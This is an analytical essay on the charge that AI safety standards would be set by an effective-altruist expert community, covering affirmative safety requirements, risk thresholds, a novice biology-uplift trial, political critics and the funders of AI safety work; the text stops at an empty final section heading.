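# The charge that AI safety standards would be written by an ideologically committed expert community

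## What is the charge, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Some proposals for governing AI would require developers to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. Critics object that the people qualified to say what counts as safe enough come mostly from one small community, effective altruism, which depends on a few donors for funding and expects AI to turn out badly. The critics argue that these people would set a standard that no developer could meet, so the rule would work as a ban.

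The objection became a theme of American politics in September 2026. That month, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". The same month, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

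### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The founders judged giving by how many lives it saved, or how much good it did, per dollar. A large part of the movement still favors malaria nets, vitamin A and vaccines on that measure. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that this work has saved about 340,000 lives.

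The same calculation led the EA movement to AI. Some members, known as longtermists, give priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe. If people not yet born count, a disaster that ended humanity would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a small cut in its probability can do more good than a great many malaria nets. Longtermists saw advanced AI as one possible source of such a disaster. Many EA adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Nolan and Forlini, they were drawn by a belief that AI could do humanity great good as well as great harm. Many chose AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values, and EA-linked funders have paid for such work for years.

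### What a developer would have to show

An affirmative safety requirement requires the developer to show that a model is safe, rather than requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for AI. Under its scheme, a regulator names the categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each, and the developer then presents evidence that its work keeps every risk below that level. The paper's sample table sets the acceptable chance at 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons leading to a major global security risk, 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from automation.

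This is modeled on nuclear power, where American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues offered their figures only as illustrations. Unlike the reactor rule, the table doesn't specify a time period, so a limit of one in 100,000 could apply to each year or to a model's whole life, which would be different rules.

The developer would make its argument in a document called a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a method in which the developer first defines the AI system and the decision at issue, then specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable, and then argues that they will not happen. The evidence might include the model's behaviour under hostile testing, studies of its internal workings, records of its training, and the company's security and emergency plans.

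### The four parts of a safety standard

A safety standard is a written set of criteria and tests for judging a model or a developer. *Safety standards*, an online essay on AI regulation, reduces it to a triggering condition and the obligations that follow. In the essay's example, the developer of a model capable of "autonomous replication" would have to spend at least 5% of the training costs on security audits, over one month, before deploying it.

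People in older industries have thought longer about what "safe" means. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that the two main international standards bodies wrote for their own drafters, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". An earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), more sharply separates evaluating a risk, which it describes as "an empirical scientific activity", from judging whether the risk is acceptable, which it describes as dependent on the society concerned.

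Whoever drafts a standard has to decide which harms count, how to measure them, how much evidence is enough, and what level of risk is acceptable. The risk threshold is the level above which a model may not go ahead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) expresses it as a likelihood and a severity of harm. In American aviation, for instance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours.

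AI companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds, under which extra safeguards apply once a model can do certain things. These are easier to test, but they are a stand-in for risk, since a model's abilities alone are not enough to estimate how likely anyone is to be harmed.

Even regulators with decades of experience still have to choose how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people varied by a factor of 100,000 across industries and countries, from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion.

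### One test taken apart

AI companies and governments both rank biological weapons among the most important risks to study, and a common worry is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the summer of 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped lab for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best language models (the programs behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

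The participants received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. They had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless laboratory virus. Together, these three tasks model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Researchers chose which harm to study before they measured anything. Hong and colleagues studied novices, but *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more and arrives sooner, because experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Experiments can show who gains more from a model, but not whether a standard should guard first against many unskilled attackers or a few skilled ones, or how biological weapons should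 rank against discrimination in hiring, which also has a row in the table by Wasil and colleagues.

Measurement is the most technical of the four parts, but the result depends a good deal on the method. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems on a computer instead of at a bench, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. In the laboratory trial, participants with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but finished no more often.

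Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later read the chat transcripts and lab notebooks. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for the DNA task, only 29 had used a combination of fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given the kind of wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an essay on safety tests, the biochemist Batalis (2026) suggests asking what each experiment measured and which claims the result supports. In this experiment, the researchers measured how much mid-2025 models helped beginners who had eight weeks and a ready-made lab.

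How much evidence is enough depends heavily on who has to produce it, so the same trial could clear a model under one rule and block it under another. So few people finished that this trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator who had to prove danger would have no case, because the success rate was 5.2% with the model and 6.6% without it. A developer who had to prove safety would also struggle, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data fit a model that cuts a novice's chances to a quarter, but they also fit one that raises them from about 7 in 100 to about 17. Statisticians can report that interval, but whether to err towards blocking a harmless model or releasing a harmful one is a value judgement, and Koessler and colleagues list it as one.

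Suppose a much larger trial confirmed the higher figure. Would a rise from 7 in 100 to 17 in 100 be too much? Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. To turn a success rate into a risk, an analyst would also need to know how many people would try, what equipment they could get and how well prepared society is. These are factual questions, but most of the answers are guesses. Experiments also can't settle how to weigh a small chance of an epidemic against the model's benefits to people developing medicines and the burden of the safeguards.

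### The charge as six premises

Critics seldom lay the argument out step by step. Written out, it has six premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. No settled science fixes the criteria, so the people who write a standard have wide discretion. The evidence here is the state of the research and of existing standards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report a lack of stable scientific consensus and point out that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models. They also describe developers measuring added risk against quite different baselines, such as human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. The amount of discretion depends on law as well as science, because a legislature or regulator that fixes the threshold itself leaves the drafters much less to decide.

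2. Few people are qualified, and most of them come from one community. Committee rosters, staff lists and careers bear on this. It contains two claims, and some critics need only the second. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world that pays "oddball drone bloggers" to study drone safety and leaves out the aviation engineers. In that picture qualified outsiders exist and nobody has hired them.

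3. The community depends on a few like-minded donors. The name that comes up most is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Grant records and accounts can show how much of an organisation's budget comes from one source. They show less about control, for which one has to know what the donor may decide. Two funders of the virus trial, for example, each had a representative on its advisory board and gave advice on the design, but had no authority over it.

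4. Its members believe that advanced AI is probably catastrophic. Surveys that ask for a number are the best evidence, and the word "probably" matters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25% in 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues, which is alarming and still well short of even odds. Olvera maintains that many EA members, including some in AI safety, do not share the view that AI will kill everyone.

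5. They would set a bar that no developer can pass. What counts here is the thresholds these experts have written and how real models have fared against them. Advocacy is weaker evidence, though it has some bearing. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a post arguing for the requirement, concedes that nobody yet has concrete answers about what evidence would suffice, and offers as one possible criterion a full or nearly full understanding of how a model makes decisions.

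6. The requirement would therefore work as a ban. This turns on legal design. A rule may apply to training or only to release, and a developer that fails may be free to add safeguards and try again. Koessler and colleagues describe softer versions in which crossing a threshold triggers further tests or a notice to the regulator. In the discussion of *Reframing the burden of proof*, another post in favour of the requirement, one commenter asked what connected it with a ban on AI development at all.

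Any one of these premises could be false while the others hold. If there are many qualified people outside EA, a government can appoint them, and the beliefs and donors of the EA members matter far less. Even if the members do expect catastrophe, they would not necessarily bend a written test to fit that belief, since people who fear a technology can still apply a rule as written.

The standard might also be impossible to meet for a reason unrelated to ideology. If nobody knows how to demonstrate that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is safe, nobody could meet a requirement to do so, even if its drafter had no ideological commitment or EA grant. The complaint would then be about the requirement rather than who wrote it.

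A close-knit community can also be lenient. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticizes the same movement from the opposite side, as too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. On that view, the danger is that its members would write a standard almost any model could pass.

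## Who makes the charge, and what do they want instead?

The people who distrust effective altruists as judges of AI safety include the president of the United States, a blogger who is friends with many of them, well-known academic critics of the AI industry, and writers who think the movement is much too soft on AI companies. They want quite different alternatives.

### The Trump administration and its allies

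The administration's complaint began with Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when a group gains control of a rule-maker, which then serves that group's interests instead of the public's. Sacks said Anthropic was to blame for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according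 to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

The accusations of capture and prohibition are hard to reconcile. A company that wants to shut out its rivals needs a standard that it can pass and they can't, but a standard that no developer could pass would stop Anthropic as well. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump ran into this difficulty himself in September 2026, when he asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies.

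By November 2025 Sacks had widened his criticism to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She lists hundreds of them and attributes more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy. Sacks argued that this money had turned Americans against AI, and cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, expected AI to do more good than harm. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy answered that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and sees enormous potential in the technology.

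Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talked about. That reply is now out of date. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But Sacks's explanation is out of date too, because by then the heads of the largest AI companies were giving the same warning in public, so people could hear it without a grant-maker's help.

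The September campaign followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who announced on September 7 that he had left Anthropic. His post drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Several AI chiefs then called for slower development. On September 14 Trump responded with a series of posts that listed fear of AI among the "hoaxes", along with the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. The Pentagon's "Americanism, not effective altruism" message came the same week, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on Fox News that the calls for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology" that he called "pretty dystopian", as Scribner reports. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described how the administration cast effective altruists as "the enemy".

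A memo about Amodei began to circulate in the White House the following week. Its author, a Trump political adviser who does not work there, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "shrimp over families", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Much of the memo concerns abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, which have no bearing on who can judge a model and which the author did not tie directly to Amodei. In a more relevant passage, on what the author called "The Anthropic knot", the adviser points out that the husband of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety.

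Accounts of the campaign often quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote of the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He wrote this in February during a contract dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, and no safety standard was at issue. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and said that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. During the dispute, the Pentagon's top research official called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

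The February quarrel produced the best argument on this side. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* grants that people may try to calculate the right moral answer, but denies that the calculation gives them any authority "to override constitutional processes". Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI systems to the military, makes the point with Lenin's idea of a vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. Without the comparison to Lenin, the objection is serious. How much risk a society accepts is a public decision, and the international standards bodies say much the same when they define tolerable risk by the values of society. But the objection is to private people making that decision, so it gives no reason to oppose an affirmative safety requirement in which Congress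 sets the threshold.

As an alternative, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. However, in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give his administration early access to their models, for review by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* called the result "awfully similar" to the system under President Biden. The same month, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter from a group named Humans First, which asked Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Effective altruists were involved in the group's origins, so some other Trump allies suspect it is a front for wealthy donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The president's supporters therefore disagree about whether anyone should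 check models before release, but those who want a check want him to run it.

### Technologists outside the movement

Venkatesh Rao has blogged alongside the rationalists, the online community closest to effective altruism, for nearly 20 years. In *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), he describes his friends there as people whose integrity equals or exceeds his own. He objects to how the movement thinks, arguing that it is good at stating uncertainty within a model but poor at doubting the model itself.

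The sample table by Wasil and colleagues, which sets the acceptable chance of AI systems escaping human control at 1 in 100,000, illustrates the distinction. Drafters could argue for months over whether the figure should be 1 in 10,000, and attach a confidence interval to either, but all of that is doubt inside the model. Doubt about the model would mean asking whether a list of catastrophes with probabilities is the right instrument for judging a technology, which harms it leaves out, and, in Rao's words, "who is entitled to perform the prioritization". A committee whose members all share the habit could look very modest about its numbers without asking those questions.

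Nuclear and aviation regulators set numerical limits too, not just effective altruists. But the regulators can check theirs against decades of reactor operation and many millions of flights, and nobody has comparable data for the escape of an AI system. Rao's objection is therefore strongest for the risks that worry effective altruists most.

Rao wants the movement "checked-and-balanced". He thinks it should accept that other moral traditions and disciplines, and practical experience, may reveal things that its framework can't represent. For a safety standard, that would presumably mean a committee that includes people who run hospitals or power grids as well as people who forecast catastrophes.

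Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system about as capable as a person across most tasks. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he reports that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received effective altruist grants. The next year, Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to Goertzel, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". Both came before Coxon worked at an AI company, and Goertzel writes that Coxon "didn't arrive at his politics as a reaction to his technical work".

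If Goertzel is right that Coxon was already frightened of AI before joining Anthropic, the resignation is weaker evidence about the inside of the company than the headlines implied. Coxon may have seen nothing new there, whereas an employee who became frightened on the job probably saw something. Goertzel doesn't argue that the early belief makes Coxon wrong, and he praises Coxon's technical ability. He is guessing when he also claims that an organised network timed the resignation for effect.

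Defenders of the AI companies' warnings use the same sort of chronology for the opposite purpose. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger long associated with the rationalists, notes that Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Alexander takes this as evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell a product or shut out competitors. It is good evidence of that, but it doesn't answer Goertzel, because a conviction from 2013 can't have come from examining today's models. The early date that counts against a financial motive is also evidence of an intellectual commitment.

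Goertzel has his own stake in the matter. He has long argued for open, decentralised development of AGI and founded SingularityNET to pursue it. Expensive safety tests would be harder for projects of that kind to afford than for a company the size of Google.

### Critics on the left and in AI ethics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, made a version of the charge years before the White House took it up. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement was "driving the research agenda" of the field and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems". She and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they regard as one family: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, a shared faith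 in a technologically transformed future drives both the people who race to build AGI and the people who warn about it. If so, appointing the second group to restrain the first would leave oversight to people who share the builders' ideology.

Torres knows the community from the inside. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk telling them in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at the time but came to agree within months.

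Most critics in this camp argue more simply that money, staff and legislators' time are limited, and that whatever goes to extinction risk does not go to harms people already suffer. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risk seriously but objects to AGI as the sole focus. To show how funders allocate resources, it cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Greenwood lists what Americans increasingly worry about (jobs, data centres, scams, violence that chatbots encourage) and asks why the best-funded experts talk about something else.

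The $336 million that one donor spent doesn't show that the donor would otherwise have funded work on biased hiring software. And if the public is increasingly worried about jobs and scams, talk of extinction has not displaced those concerns. The argument is stronger when applied to a safety standard, because a standard protects people only from the harms its drafters include. Wasil and colleagues included hiring discrimination in their table, so concern about catastrophe does not have to exclude other harms. Still, drafters must decide how demanding a standard should be for each harm, and those who think extinction is at stake have a strong reason to concentrate on preventing it.

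These critics mostly want ordinary government. Greenwood's model is the "lengthy, boring, and bureaucratic process" by which American officials regulated consumer drones, with studies done by aviation engineers. AlgorithmWatch wants rules for the systems already in use. Torres (2026) sees an opening in Congress after the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterms and, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announces plans for an institute to warn newly elected progressives about the ideologies behind the race to AGI.

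These critics oppose effective altruism, but they have not allied with the administration or sided with effective altruists against it. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 told readers that "the enemy of my enemy is not my friend" and declined to side with the company, citing Anthropic's alignment with effective altruists.

### Critics who think the movement is too close to the industry

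Williams published his essay on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). The next day, Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company now employed many new millionaires and billionaires who were effective altruists or at least "EA-curious". Torres had predicted that the movement would receive billions of dollars as a result. If so, a good part of the funding for AI safety would depend on the share price of a company whose models need to be evaluated.

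The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move from the movement's largest funder to Anthropic shows how the conflict arises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or watch its shares fall, but admitted "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was taking shares at all, arguing that somebody whose work includes evaluating the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, shouldn't lose huge sums if the evaluation comes out badly. Greenwood suspects a social version of the same conflict among safety researchers and company employees who share group houses and go to the same parties.

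These critics and the Trump administration predict opposite results from the same ties. Sankar and Sacks expect effective altruists to write standards that are too strict, while Williams's argument implies standards that are too lax. Both might be right about different people. A campaigner who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone has a reason to fail every model, and an engineer with Anthropic shares has a reason to pass Anthropic's. Someone with both the belief and the shares has conflicting reasons, and a list of that person's connections will not show which is stronger.

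Some people who worry about AI publicly criticize AI companies, which fits neither account of a single interest. The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking that now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who considers AI extremely dangerous, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked Anthropic draft bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. The conflict of interest applies to those who hold shares or depend on donors who do.

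Williams wants humanists to take over leadership from the movement. Carlsmith's commenter, more narrowly, wanted to keep people with shares away from the evaluation.

### Labels, ties and coordination

A common answer to all these critics is that the people they name are not effective altruists. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has told interviewers that he is not a member. These statements are credible about the label, but someone can drop the label and keep the beliefs, the friends and the grants. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

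Rao avoids the problem by counting anyone whose thinking was formed by the movement's ideas, whether or not they belong to it. His definition includes the people who changed their labels, but it also includes almost anyone who reasons about catastrophe with probabilities, even some who have never dealt with the movement.

Olvera's better reply is that the movement's members disagree. One wing puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50%, but Olvera says it does not represent most of AI safety. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, found that wing's best-known book disappointing. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on computer chips, cybersecurity, nuclear risk or export controls, and many entered it through AI safety training programmes without being involved in effective altruism. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes a movement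 that can't agree on its future. Some members expect it to fade away, others want to return to global health and animal welfare, and MacAskill wants it to take on a wider set of problems that advanced AI creates.

Olvera is reporting on acquaintances, which is no substitute for a count. After many conversations, Olvera also concludes that more people in the pessimistic wing believe in a smaller chance of disaster than they let on, and "convey certainty to spur action". This helps the critics, who don't want thresholds set by experts who would misstate their estimates to get a result.

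Disagreement inside the movement also makes it harder to prove that anyone is directing it. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation in a Stanford student newspaper, alleges a "premeditated effort" behind an open letter of July 2026, in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Wang shows that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at its San Francisco conference in 2016 and was a director at a philanthropy that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. The evidence on Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is thinner, and includes a job at an institute that promotes technological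 progress and a donation to a political committee that gets most of its money, indirectly, from Anthropic.

Hedley's ties are real and public, but the premeditation is Wang's inference. People who have worried about AI for ten years tend to attend the same conferences, work for the same few employers and help with the same letters, so their ties would look much the same with or without a plan. Showing that there was a plan would require evidence such as messages, minutes, or money with instructions attached. The same caution applies to critics who list the personal ties of METR, a US nonprofit that tests frontier models, and to the press investigations of 2023.

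### When an expert's affiliation is relevant evidence

Adelstein also replied to Sacks that AI developers themselves see some chance of extinction, and that some wealthy people's agreement with this view "isn't an argument against it". He was objecting to what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its source.

He is right wherever other people can check the evidence. In the virus trial by Hong and colleagues, the beliefs of whoever paid for the laboratory do not change how many novices finished. A sceptic can recompute the confidence interval, read the protocol or run the trial again, but listing the donors does not refute the result.

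However, nobody can check the studies that researchers chose not to run. If one community picks the questions, every published result could be accurate and the research as a whole could still mislead, for example if it included twenty careful papers on pandemics and none on fraud. Knowing researchers' affiliations does little to help readers judge whether a given result is true, but it does more to explain why the researchers studied that question rather than another.

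The reply is weakest for discretionary judgements. No experiment could show that 1 in 100,000 is the right limit on the chance of losing control of AI. Experts who choose such figures draw partly on their own values. The public can't test the choice afterwards, so facts about the experts are among the few things it can use to decide whether to trust it. Similarly, a patient who can't read a scan can reasonably ask whether the surgeon earns more by operating.

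How much an expert's affiliation should count depends on whether it would lead them to the same verdict regardless of the facts. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and an expert who condemns 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones declares it unsafe. Their estimate should rise to about 53%. If the verdict comes instead from an alarmist who condemns 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones, their estimate should rise only to about 22%, since the alarmist was likely to condemn the model either way. But if the alarmist passes the model, the estimate should drop to about 2%, slightly lower than after a pass from the first expert. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general. Prejudiced experts are worth hearing when they find against their prejudice, as when an Anthropic shareholder says that Anthropic's model is unsafe.

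Nobody can infer those rates from an expert's forum account or grant. An affiliation is a reason to examine an expert's past verdicts, but it can't replace them. Worry about extreme AI risk is also harder to dismiss as one community's creed when people with different ties share it. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe. That agreement doesn't settle what a safety test should require.

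The critics have affiliations too. Sacks invests in technology companies, Palantir sells AI to the Pentagon, and the Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit" has money in an AI company. The same test applies to them. Weiss-Blatt's map of donors is as reliable as the grant records behind it, regardless of who circulates it. When Trump tells Americans that a strong president is the only guardrail they need, he is asking them to trust a discretionary judgement, which is what his allies object to effective altruists doing.

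## Who pays for the people who study and test AI safety?

Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of what the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025. Its share is falling in 2026 as other donors expand, including a foundation that owns a large part of OpenAI. The grant records therefore give a good deal of support to the critics' premise that the field depends on a few like-minded donors. The premise has much less support in the case of METR, the evaluator the critics single out, which does not name Coefficient Giving among its donors.

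### The largest donor

In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety research, AI security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). It committed $351 million in 2025 and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That would bring the three-year total to more than $1.5 billion. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

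The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gets about $400 million for 2025 by adding up the public grants from two of the organisation's funds, so the total depends somewhat on what is counted. Both figures are much smaller than the $7 billion the organisation has given away since 2011 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), which covers every cause it supports, including global health and farm animals.

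In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation's AI giving might not "increase dramatically" this year, but that giving is now on course to nearly triple.

To spend at this rate, Coefficient Giving has loosened its procedures. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The staff consider it part of their job to help create organisations that they think should exist but don't.

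These habits are more relevant to the charge than the totals are, because a funder that helps to found institutes strongly influences which questions researchers study. Berger warns in his letter against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", but a list of grants can't show whether his staff follow that advice.

### Other donors and AI fortunes

The bulletin's estimates for the six largest funders, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

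| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share drops from 75% to 57%. The forecasts are rough. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. An earlier donor, the FTX Future Fund, is missing because it collapsed in 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

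Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of advisers recommend grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommendations, including $548,000 for METR and $756,000 for GovAI, whose researchers wrote the Koessler et al. paper on risk thresholds. It also lists $516,000 for Encode AI, which later helped to organise the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. One donor thus supports people who test models, people who study where thresholds should lie and people who campaign for regulation.

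The same list is relevant to the complaint that concern about extinction risk crowds out concern about present harms. Applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total, and applications aimed at both fairness and freedom received another $10.7 million. The fund had set up a separate panel of fairness advisers and expected it to recommend $2–4 million, but the panel recommended $1.8 million. Tallinn's priorities may explain the low figure, or the panel may have seen few applications it liked.

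A growing share of the money comes from the AI industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. He also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion, though only some of it would go to AI safety.

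The Next Web concluded that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That is an exaggeration for 2025. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion to all causes that year, and about four-fifths came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook. Other donors provided more than $200 million, but the letter doesn't specify how much came from people with Anthropic shares. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If the forecasts of new giving are even roughly right, The Next Web's description will be much more accurate in a few years.

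### What the evaluators live on

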